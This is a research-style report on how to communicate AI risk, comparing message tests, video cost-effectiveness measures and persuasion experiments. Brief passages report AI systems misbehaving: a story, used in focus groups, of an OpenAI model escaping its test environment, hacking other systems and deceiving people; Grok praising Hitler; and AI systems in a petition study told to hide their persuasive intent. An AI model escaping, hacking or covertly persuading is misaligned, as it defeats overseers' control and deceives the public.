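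A recontact survey would not be hard to run. Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that lets researchers invite the same people back. Their third experiment, with 4,800 people, was also large enough to detect an effect half as big as the one it found. On the same five-point scale, extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity for present harms by 0.12 points, and that difference was significant before the correction for multiple tests. So if most participants had returned a month later, the researchers could probably have distinguished a halved effect from no effect.

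### The case for concrete harms

Many people who work on public campaigns think extinction is the wrong subject to lead with. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI. They give three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and cling harder to what they already believe when they get one.
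- Almost everyone underestimates exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves very quickly feels unrealistic.
- People engage poorly with dangers that they can't connect to their own lives.

They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. The Observatory's results seem to conflict with the first reason, because Yudkowsky's article was a very stark reminder of death, yet it raised estimates more than any other item in its group.

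The message test is better evidence. In October 2025 the team showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each of 15 questions displayed four messages, and respondents picked the most and least motivating for actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, so each person saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last, below weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

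A ranking of this kind shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them work. If a message about jobs made 6% of people sign a petition and one about extinction made 5% sign, extinction would rank last despite doing nearly as well. If neither made anyone sign, one would still rank first. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist, and without it the theme's average was neutral. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

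Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a randomised trial in March 2026 that comes closer to measuring action. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On the trial's index, messages about environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

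The top harm scores exactly 100, so the index probably expresses each harm relative to the best performer. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. One common way to build such an index is to divide each harm's effect by the largest effect, in which case extinction had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harm. Another is to score each measure separately, giving the weakest harm 0 and the strongest 100, and then average the scores. This second method can make a trivial difference look large. If 28% of people signed the petition after reading about the environment and 25% after reading about extinction, and every other harm fell in between, the two would score 100 and 0 on that measure.

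The size of the trial matters for the same reason. Social Change Lab planned eight groups in its Manifund funding proposal for this research. If the trial kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, and the margin of error on a difference in petition signing between two groups was about 6 percentage points. Anyone choosing a message should look at the share who signed in each group before relying on the index.

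Still, messages about extinction came last in two tests that used different methods in different countries, so it is fairly likely that they do little to move the general public to act. The results are much less consistent on which messages work better. Messages about jobs did best in the American test, which included no environmental messages, but came well below environmental ones in the British test. Rankings of this kind also go out of date quickly. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, left data centres out of its October 2025 study of 16 worries about AI, and noted that the subject had become more prominent while the study was under way.

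How much people worry about a harm doesn't reliably predict whether they will act on it. According to *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the communications consultancy Teneo, the British public and politicians worry more about safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control than about jobs. But in Social Change Lab's trial, Britons were much more willing to act on job losses than on extinction. Both findings can be true if people fear a loss of control but can't think of anything to do about it.

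Even a successful campaign on present harms might do little about catastrophic ones. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about, for example, chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. These rules would also apply to more dangerous systems. But they accept that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots and consider the problem solved.

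### The case for talking about extinction

Advocates who talk about extinction mostly do so because it is what they fear. A group that believes superintelligence would kill everyone, but campaigns on water use because that message tests better, invites the charge of manipulation. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, has already made that charge in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn it against AI. He also thinks the public already overestimates the environmental harm that data centres do. Ng is not a neutral adviser, because he opposes most of what these groups want, but a campaign that led with the environment would have to answer his factual claim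 about data centres.

The choice of message also depends on what a campaign demands. Participants in Social Change Lab's trial could sign a petition for AI regulation in general, which someone worried about energy bills can support as easily as someone worried about extinction. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and an argument about jobs or water seems unlikely to lead anyone to support that. The messages might rank differently in a trial that offered a petition for a ban.

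More than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties have publicly backed AI safety measures after ControlAI, which had a team of three, approached them about extinction risk. This is evidence against the fear that politicians will dismiss anyone who raises extinction. It does not show that extinction works better than other subjects, because nobody approached a similar group of parliamentarians with a message about jobs.

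Another common objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this, and found no consistent sign of it. In the first experiment, extinction headlines also slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for present harms. In the second, ratings of how serious present harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support, though the fall narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so a fall of more than about 0.2 is unlikely. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses these experiments to argue that one worry about AI tends to strengthen others.

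The experiments address only part of the objection. A person can worry about one thing without worrying less about another, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose a subject. That kind of distraction would not show up in a survey of individuals.

Events may also have changed how the public responds. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives. His warning spread far more widely than earlier resignations and open letters. One difference, according to Fortune (2026), was that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. In a POLITICO poll of 2,064 Americans the following week, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity,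 according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

That article concludes that the warnings moved public opinion, but its evidence is weak because the earlier poll it cites asked a different question. In October 2025, YouGov found that 53% of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The earlier poll used the phrase "moderate risk", and someone can see a moderate risk of an event without thinking it likely. Still, Seismic and Social Change Lab both ran their message tests before September, while extinction was a less familiar subject, and neither has shown that its ranking of messages still holds.

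Some campaigners avoid choosing between existential risk and existing harms by campaigning on both. Da Rui and Fournes made PauseAI's case for a movement built on existential risk, but in February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with existing harms. About 300 people came, half from each group, according to PauseAI UK. It was the largest protest yet about AI risk, but on those figures a march about extinction alone would have drawn about 150 people.

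Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes US focus groups held in July and August, in which participants recorded their reactions while listening to a script. The first version argued that people should take catastrophe seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and deceived people. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risk now seemed plausible to both groups.

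Engagious recommends starting with present problems, then telling the story of the escaped model, before raising catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it. This recommendation still needs testing, because focus groups are small, the participants heard one another's reactions, and the second script differed from the first in other ways, such as admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction. A survey experiment could vary only the order of the parts, or only whether the story is included, and ask participants to sign something at the end.

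### Starting opinion and response

A group's response to a message, meaning how far the message moves its opinion, is different from its starting opinion. Polls regularly show that some groups worry about AI more than others, and campaigners often use these polls to decide whom to persuade, but they measure only starting opinion. Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men support a rule, and that a video raises support to 66% among women and 46% among men. The video raises support by 6 points in both groups, even though they started 20 points apart.

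In large experiments on other subjects, different audiences respond to messages in similar ways. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck combined 59 randomised experiments on American campaign advertisements and found similar effects across groups, including supporters of different parties. A 2026 megastudy, a single experiment that tested many climate messages side by side on 13,544 participants, found that people who disagree about climate change still tend to move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they read the same message.

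If AI-risk messages shift opinion by similar amounts across audiences, a group that wants to change average opinion gains little from tailoring its videos to women or Democrats, and might as well reach whoever is cheapest to reach. Starting opinion matters more for mobilisation, because the same shift is more likely to lead someone to write a letter if they were already close to writing one.

Differences in how groups respond to a message are also much harder to measure than differences in their opinions. An experiment just large enough to detect a message's overall effect would need four times as many people to detect a difference of that size between men's and women's responses, and sixteen times as many to detect a difference half that size. None of the AI-risk studies has nearly enough people to do this for a small effect.

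A message can seem to affect one group less than another because most of that group already agreed. If a message multiplies each group's odds of agreeing (the number who agree divided by the number who don't) by 1.5, agreement rises from 50% to 60% in one group but only from 90% to 93% in another. Comparing percentage-point changes makes the second group seem harder to persuade, although the message multiplied the odds by the same amount in both.

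### Party, sex, age and country

Most of the evidence on AI risk and party measures the opinions people already hold. In the AP-NORC poll, for example, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast. There is little evidence beyond hints about how each party responds to messages. In Seismic's ranking, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The conservatives Engagious recruited disliked "more regulation" in general but grudgingly accepted specific rules, such as a duty to report incidents, and some of the men worried that nothing would bind China. Liberals liked the same rules but doubted that anyone would enforce them. These are differences in which wording or policy people prefer, and the two sides may still respond equally to a given message.

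There is slightly more evidence that men and women differ. In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, women were more worried than men. In the first study by the Existential Risk Observatory, women's estimates of the risk rose about 4 points more than men's, and people with a bachelor's degree moved about 3 points more than others. The difference between the sexes is statistically significant, but the study also looked for differences by age, education, country and field of work, so it could still be due to chance. One reader pointed out that participants from Prolific also tend to be more liberal and better educated than the public. Nobody has repeated the result with a comparison group.

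Age affects which subjects appeal to people. Seismic found that Americans over 65 responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, although few of them have young children or are still working. People aged 25 to 34 preferred messages about inequality. Existential risk had its best result among those aged 18 to 24, where it came only fourth of the six themes. Young adults have also become more worried about AI in general. SmarterArticles reports that by mid-2026, 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority Pew had recorded in that age group.

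Survey results from different countries are hard to compare because the form of the question often affects the answers more than the country does. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. Only about 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. Two years later, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk when a POLITICO poll raised the subject. Britons may well be less worried than Americans, but most of that gap probably comes from the prompt and the two years between the polls.

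Two surveys of the same country can lead to opposite advice. Teneo calls British opinion on AI finely balanced and the country "still persuadable". Diffusion's *UK Compass*, which surveyed 2,774 British adults, concludes that the public "has already made up its mind" and overwhelmingly wants more active regulation. The two reports may be measuring different things, since people can be unsure whether AI is good for Britain and still be sure they want rules for it. If so, an AI-risk group could expect a video to change feelings about the technology more easily than support for regulation, which is already high.

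Diffusion also found that views were broadly consistent across demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues instead grouped respondents to their five-country survey by attitude. They recommend two of these groups, both more likely than average to take civic action. One consists of educated city-dwellers who like technology but fear for their jobs. People in the other are older and more affluent, and worry more about society than about themselves.

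Groups of this kind are useful for finding likely volunteers but of little use for understanding persuasion. Researchers define them by people's existing attitudes, so the groups naturally react differently to messages about those attitudes. Nobody has shown that a message changes minds more in one of these groups than in another.

### AI researchers and lawmakers

Prior knowledge is the only trait for which the AI-risk studies suggest a real difference in response, and a study of specialists is consistent with the pattern at Harvard. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read excerpts from well-known writing on AI safety. They liked the excerpts, especially one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and afterwards were slightly more inclined to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though the shift was too small to distinguish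 from chance.

Specialists may be hard to move because they have heard the arguments before and made up their minds, or because they know better counterarguments. A new argument or new evidence might move the first group, while the second would want their counterarguments answered. Many experts worry about something else. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that about 3% of researchers named an existential threat as what worried them most about AI. A larger group mentioned the control of future systems, and many more mentioned what people do with AI outside the laboratory.

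Lawmakers and their staff matter most for policy, but no experiment has compared how different messages about AI risk affect them. The nearest evidence is the experiment with newspaper opinion pieces, which moved political professionals less than members of the public. Most legislators are probably new to the technical arguments, so the Harvard result would suggest that they are fairly easy to move. But they are also used to people trying to persuade them, which would make them harder to move.

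Advocates could test part of this cheaply. A group could offer a briefing on extinction to a randomly chosen half of the roughly 7,400 US state legislators and a briefing on job losses to the other half, then count how many in each half accept. If about 5% accepted, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1 percentage point, small enough to show whether mentioning extinction makes legislators less likely to accept.

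## What viewing figures show, and whether hits can be picked in advance

Hardly any funders of videos about AI risk have a randomised test of the videos' effects. They do have viewing figures, which are free and available within hours. These measure how many people started a video and how long they watched, but not whether anyone changed their mind. They are also a weak guide to which video will do well next.

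### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to turn viewing figures into a measure of value. Their model was GiveWell, which compares global-health charities by the good they do per dollar. Their unit, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, is a minute of watching, weighted for who watches and what the video conveys. The score for a channel is

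views × length × share watched × A × F × M ÷ cost

The first three terms give the minutes that people actually watched. When a creator did not supply figures, Abramovitch and Chen usually assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The other three terms are weights:

- A is for the audience. An average person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and most audiences should score between 1 and 10.
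- F is for fidelity, or how much a minute of the video gets across compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If two minutes of a video are worth one of his, F is 0.5.
- M is for the alignment of the message with what the person doing the sum wants viewers to hear. It runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite.

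Cost includes the market value of unpaid work, minus any income from advertising and sponsors.

For Miles's own channel, Abramovitch and Chen estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing and a cost of $1 million, or $100,000 a year. F is 1 by definition, they appear to have set M at 1 as well, and they gave his audience a weight of 12:

31.6 million × 12 × 1 × 1 ÷ $1 million ≈ 379 per dollar

They considered a score of 150 to 300 per dollar typical of a good channel, so Miles does very well. But they gave the audience of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, a weight of only 4. If Miles's audience were given the same weight, Miles's score would fall to 126, below that range, for the same amount of viewing time.

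The weights matter even more for Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips about AI safety. By Trazzi's count, people had watched 4.15 million minutes of them. Abramovitch thought the clips had cost $26,000, which works out to 160 minutes per dollar before weighting. Abramovitch and Chen gave them an overall weight of 0.1, which reduces the figure to 16, while Trazzi thought the weight should be about 1, which would leave it almost unchanged.

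When people complained about the weights, Abramovitch replied that anyone can copy the spreadsheet and enter their own. That is fair, and it makes the disagreements easy to see. But it also means the published ranking depends heavily on one person's values.

### Where the audience weight came from

Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a high weight after asking about 50 people which AI-safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, or at a regular social event. Trazzi objected that Miles was the first to make such videos, so people already in these circles were bound to think of him.

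The weight suits a funder who wants to recruit researchers. Abramovitch said he would rather reach a poor computer-science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami, and that Miles's viewers include many young people who like science and mathematics. A campaign to pass a law might prefer the developer, who may be more likely to vote and to know a member of Congress.

Abramovitch and Chen suggest that an audience of only the US president might deserve a weight of a billion, the top of their scale. One minute of the president's attention would then count for more than the entire weighted total they calculated for Miles, 379 million. If that is even roughly right, the most important fact about a video is whether a few powerful people saw it, which viewing figures don't show.

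Drew Spartz, the video-maker whose retitled video drew 10 million views, proposed weighting views by what advertisers pay for them. Advertisers pay roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views of a long YouTube video, and 10 to 100 times less for short clips. This at least replaces one person's opinion with a market price, but advertisers pay for people who are likely to buy things, and those may not be the people most likely to influence policy.

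### Errors in the raw figures

The unweighted numbers were also unreliable. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, that people had watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes, and that the estimate had left out about 97 million minutes from his appearances on another channel, Computerphile. With these figures his score is 13 to 15 times higher, depending on whether his earliest videos count. Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about cost, since the original $1 million included the value of his unpaid time. Even at $1 million, the extra viewing more than quadruples his score.

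Trazzi also found that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to the institute's whole channel, and the podcast itself had about 1 million. Viewers of Trazzi's own most popular podcasts watched 12% of them on average, about a third of the share that Abramovitch and Chen assumed. A ranking with errors this large can at most separate the best channels from the worst.

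Abramovitch and Chen compared their results with the cost of buying attention. A dollar buys about 8 minutes of viewing through YouTube advertising or a Super Bowl commercial, and would pay someone on the average world income to watch for 10 minutes. Good channels therefore look 20 or 30 times better than advertising. But much of that advantage comes from the weights. Without them, Miles's original figure is 32 minutes per dollar, about four times the figure for YouTube advertising.

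These averages also leave out channels that failed. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites an estimate that AI-safety videos yield about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as a reason to pay 20 newcomers to make videos for three months. But some newcomers never find an audience, and a list of channels that people can name includes few of those. Abramovitch also acknowledged that the measure gives the average return on past spending, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar would achieve.

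### Watching, believing and acting

One reader compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents. Abramovitch agreed that minutes are only a proxy, and said that funders really want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. He defended the proxy by arguing that people rarely act after a one-minute clip but sometimes do after a long podcast or a book.

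The little evidence on action suggests that what a video asks viewers to do matters more than how much it is watched. A small channel called Siliconversations made a video entirely about emailing elected representatives through a tool built by ControlAI. According to Trazzi, it produced more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI drew 1.4 million views but fewer emails, less than one for every 700 views. A funder who looked only at viewing figures would have preferred the second video. However, the two audiences probably also differed in other ways, and some people who saw the second video may act years later.

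Michael Dickens, another reader, questioned whether the hundredth minute of viewing is worth as much as the first. He ranked the channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, compared with 7 for Miles. Abramovitch replied that long videos lose only a little of their value per minute. He was fairly sure he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. If every minute counted equally, 3.3 million people watching for an hour would match the larger audience, so he too seems to discount later minutes somewhat.

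Experiments on persuasion give some support to Dickens. Newspaper opinion pieces that took two to four minutes to read changed people's views substantially, and half of the effect remained after a month. No experiment has compared a short and a long version of the same AI-risk video, so nobody knows how much the extra minutes add.

Dividing by cost caused another argument. Rational Animations had the most views of any channel on the list but came eighth. Abramovitch answered that it had spent $4.4 million, more than all the others combined, and that it came eighth even without the weights. Dividing by cost is right for judging value for money, but it can produce strange results. Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, cost about $750,000 and earned $500,000, so its score was calculated using the remaining $250,000. If it had earned $700,000, its score would have been five times as high with the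 same audience. A show that broke even would need no donations, yet its score would be infinite.

The measure also penalises new shows because it leaves out future growth. The host of Doom Debates, a show near the bottom of the ranking, wanted its score to reflect the possibility that it would keep growing exponentially. Dickens agreed, and thought most of the show's value came from the chance that it would become far more popular. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would predict plenty of it. Excluding it is sensible in a review of past results, but a funder looking for the next hit has to estimate it.

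### The first AI in Context videos

AI in Context is a YouTube channel that 80,000 Hours started in 2025, and it has published unusually detailed accounts of what it spent and got. Its first long video dramatised the scenario *AI 2027*. The second told how Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Hitler. By December 2025 the team had these results:

| | *AI 2027* video | Grok video |
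|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

Both videos did far better than advertising on the last measure. The same team made them in the same style at nearly the same cost, but the first got more than three times as much attention per dollar, a large difference even allowing for its three extra months online.

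The team had no good data on who was watching or whether viewers changed their behaviour, and it had not decided what it wanted them to do. Likes and subscriptions are actions of a sort, but subscribing takes one click and doesn't commit viewers to anything. One critic, Matt Reardon, thought the first video told a story without making much of an argument. If so, its effect on opinion may fade fairly quickly, since Coppock found that messages have longer-lasting effects when they give people new information.

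The team estimated that an hour of watching is worth anywhere between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Readers come looking for career advice and have to concentrate, while viewers mostly come across a video by chance. However, most viewers would never have found the organisation otherwise.

The team's estimates of what an hour of watching is worth span a hundredfold range, from 1/300 to 1/3 of an hour's reading. An hour of watching cost the team about 11 cents for the first video and 39 cents for the second, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between $0.33 and $33 for the first and between $1.17 and $117 for the second. The team concluded that even the pessimistic end compared well with other programmes it thinks worthwhile. The comparison with the average for 80,000 Hours as a whole is less clear. In 2024 the organisation spent about $18 for each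 hour that people engaged with its work. Assuming an average hour of engagement is worth an hour's reading, the first video cost less than that average if an hour of watching is worth more than 1/164 of an hour's reading, and the second did if it is worth more than 1/46. Both thresholds fall inside the team's range.

### How uneven audiences are

Before releasing the first video, the team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported nearly two million in the first week and 5.1 million by September. By March 2026 the total had passed 10 million, at least 200 times the team's highest estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reported over three million views for the second video.

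The table sets these beside three other videos about AI risk.

| Video | Approximate views |
|---|---|
| AI in Context on *AI 2027* | 10 million |
| AI in Context on Grok | 3 million |
| Rational Animations with ControlAI | 1.4 million |
| *Writing Doom*, a short film about superintelligence | 507,000 |
| Siliconversations on emailing representatives | 80,000 |

The first video has two-thirds of all the views in the table. The table covers only five videos that people in the field thought worth discussing, and views would be even more uneven if it included the forgotten ones. Views are also concentrated within single channels. Three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war account for about 12 million of the 17 million views on the Future of Life Institute's channel.

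Views are spread so unevenly across videos that the average is a poor forecast. The five videos averaged 3 million views, but three of them had fewer than 1.5 million each. A funder who pays for a handful of videos will usually get fewer views than the average suggests.

### Can anyone foresee a hit?

Chana Messinger, who runs the AI in Context team, warned beforehand that the second video would probably do worse than the first, because an extreme result is usually partly due to luck. It did, but it still got over 50 times as many views as the most optimistic forecast for the first video. In its announcement of the second video, *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, the team treated the video as a test of whether it had some sense of how to make a successful one.

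A rough calculation shows how much two hits should count as evidence of skill. Suppose one new team in ten is skilled, a skilled team has a 50% chance of passing a million views with each video, and any other team has a 2% chance. The chance that a team is skilled then rises from 10% to about 74% after one hit and almost 99% after a second.

But the channel already had more than 150,000 subscribers when the team released the second video, most of them thanks to the first. If an audience that size gave even an unskilled team a 20% chance of a second hit, the chance that this team is skilled would be about 87%. These probabilities are invented, but funders can still conclude that a second success on the same channel is weaker evidence of skill than a first success on a new one.

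The team's experience also suggests that even skilled people have trouble predicting reach. People were more likely to click on the second video than the first when YouTube offered it, and they watched a larger share of it, both common signs of quality. Hank Green told his followers to watch the second video twice so that YouTube would recommend it to everyone, but the team saw no clear rise in views. Viewers shared the first video more, though, and about 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the second.

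The effects of small choices are hard to predict too. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes how the team makes dozens of versions of each video's thumbnail, the small picture that advertises it, then lets YouTube show different versions to different people for about six hours. The team made at least two of the three winning thumbnails after launch. It once tested thumbnails beforehand with paid advertisements, but the results did not match later results.

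### An experiment on luck

In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment that helps explain why hits are hard to predict. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate copies of the site, where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song. Every copy began with the same songs and no downloads.

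When people could see what others had chosen, the most popular songs pulled further ahead, and different songs won in different copies. One song ranked 26th among people who chose on their own, but first in one copy and 40th in another. Success became even more unequal and harder to predict when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity.

The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Watts later wrote that a song in the top five for quality had about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads. A song picked at random would have had about a 10% chance.

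YouTube resembles the version with the ranked list, because it recommends videos that are already doing well. A funder can therefore hope to avoid the worst projects and improve its odds several times over, but not to predict which project will do best. Even that may be optimistic, because a funder often has only a proposal and a creator's earlier work to judge by, while Salganik and colleagues could judge each song's quality from the independent choices of hundreds of people among the finished recordings.

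Hits are much easier to recognise once they have started than to predict. The *AI 2027* video got almost a fifth of its eventual 10 million views in a week. A funder could pay for several modest videos and reserve some money to translate, advertise or follow up whichever one becomes popular.

### Predicting persuasion

A video's spread depends on what people share and what YouTube recommends, so small early differences can grow. Because persuasion mostly happens one viewer at a time, a survey experiment can measure it before the video is released.

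Political campaigns already test advertisements to see which persuade best. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed every test that American campaigns had run on one commercial platform, Swayable, during the 2018 and 2020 elections. These 146 experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The differences in persuasiveness between advertisements were small but large enough to matter. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited use in predicting which would work best, and a feature that helped in one election did not reliably help in another, so campaigns had to test their advertisements to find out.

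A hypothetical example shows how much testing can help. A group has five versions of an advertisement, which raise support for a law by 2 percentage points on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. The group shows each version to 1,000 people and picks the one with the highest support afterwards. Because of chance, this will often not be the best version, but its true effect will average about 2.6 points, roughly 30% more than that of a version picked at random.

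At $5 a response, the test costs $25,000. A group with $1 million to spend on advertising would gain about 28% more persuasion after paying for the test. A group with $105,000 would only break even, and a group with less would do better to skip the test and buy more airtime. Hewitt and colleagues likewise concluded that testing mainly benefits campaigns with enough money to show the winning advertisement widely.

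For AI-risk videos, differences in reach will usually matter more than differences in persuasiveness. One video may reach 100 times as many people as another, while the best of several reasonable versions might persuade perhaps twice as well as the worst. Testing matters most when some videos persuade nobody, because a larger audience can't make up for that. Three of the four issue advertisements that Kalla and Broockman studied persuaded nobody.

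These tests are also limited because a viral video may attract viewers who already agree with it, unlike the people paid to watch it in a test.

### Better evidence than viewing figures

Multiplying the audience by the share of people persuaded in a survey can misstate how many people were convinced. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory used this method, with a conversion rate of 22%, to estimate that its media work had convinced about 1.8 million people. Most of the audience figures were newspaper circulation, which includes people who never opened the article, and the founder admitted that they might be too high. The Observatory's surveys also had no comparison group. Surveying a video's viewers and non-viewers a month later would not solve that problem, because people who chose to watch may already have held different views.

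YouTube could test a video's effect most cleanly by hiding it from a random tenth of the people who would otherwise be recommended it, then surveying both groups. Creators can't do this themselves. Google offers a similar test for paid advertisements, but its surveys come soon after exposure, so they don't show whether any effect lasts.

Creators can choose where to buy promotion, though. A group could advertise its video in a random half of the country's media markets and compare the two halves. Measuring the difference with an opinion survey would be impractical. If the promotion led an extra 5% of people to watch, and support among them was still 3 points higher a month later, average support in those markets would rise by only 0.15 points, which would take about 1.7 million responses in each half to detect. Counting actions is far more practical. ControlAI's email tool, for example, needs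 people's approximate location to find their representatives, so the group could count the emails from each area without a survey.

Researchers could measure an AI-risk video's effect on opinions by adapting the placebo design that Broockman and colleagues developed for canvassing. They would survey a panel of ordinary adults, then send everyone a link with a neutral description, such as "a new video about technology". Half the links would lead to the AI-risk video and half to an unrelated one. A month later, the researchers would survey only the people who had clicked.

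Suppose the researchers invite 10,000 people and 40% click. Each video would then have 2,000 viewers, enough to measure a difference in support to within about 3 points. Sending the video to half of a panel, sending nothing to the other half and surveying everyone would require more than 20,000 responses for the same precision. At $5 per response, surveying the 4,000 people who clicked would cost $20,000, plus the first survey and replacements for people who drop out. For comparison, 80,000 Hours spent $160,000 making the *AI 2027* video.

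## Whether public concern moves lawmakers

Even if a test like this showed that a video had a lasting effect on opinion, no law would change until some viewers acted, other people noticed and lawmakers responded. Researchers have tested each of these steps in experiments, though almost never on AI. They found that campaigns can get people to act without first changing their opinions, and that a few messages from constituents can sometimes change legislators' votes on little-known bills. There is much weaker evidence that widespread concern changes national law on a contested subject.

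### From attitude to action

Most persuasion studies measure opinion rather than action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion leads to action in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked with an AI system for about seven minutes. With most of them, the system argued for signing a real petition on a subject such as facial recognition, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. A comparison group discussed a neutral topic with it, such as recycling. The researchers counted people as signing only if they then went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

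The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed opinion most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second.

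The results for factual arguments are more convincing. In the first experiment, conversations full of facts about the issue moved opinion almost three times as much as other conversations, but did no better at getting signatures. In the second, factual arguments were among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinion but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16 points compared with about 20 for the others. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21 points.

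These comparisons suggest that a campaign can't pick its best call to action by testing which message changes the most minds. But they compare types of conversation, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign than those who didn't.

The conversations also changed opinion mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. This is encouraging for an AI-risk group, because polls suggest that most people already accept much of what it says. The group could get more signatures by asking those people to sign than by explaining the danger to them again. However, Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have the conversations, and signing a petition takes little effort. They also told the AI systems to hide their intent to persuade, which an advocacy group could not copy without deceiving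 its own supporters.

A message can move opinion and action in opposite directions. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes two experiments in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people on behalf of a climate group. Some people received the group's usual message, and others received it with an extra paragraph on how climate change threatened either their food supply or their health. Both paragraphs made opinions more favourable to environmental action, but they reduced the number of people who signed a petition by 15% and 13% relative to the usual message. Levine and Kline attribute this to people feeling short of time and money when they think about a personal threat, which makes them less willing to give either.

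In Social Change Lab's British trial, warnings about job losses, a personal threat, moved people to act more than warnings about extinction did. This gives AI-risk groups some reason not to rule out talking about threats to the reader. But the trial compared one threat with another, so it can't show whether either would have worked better than a plain request to sign. A group could easily include such a request in its next test.

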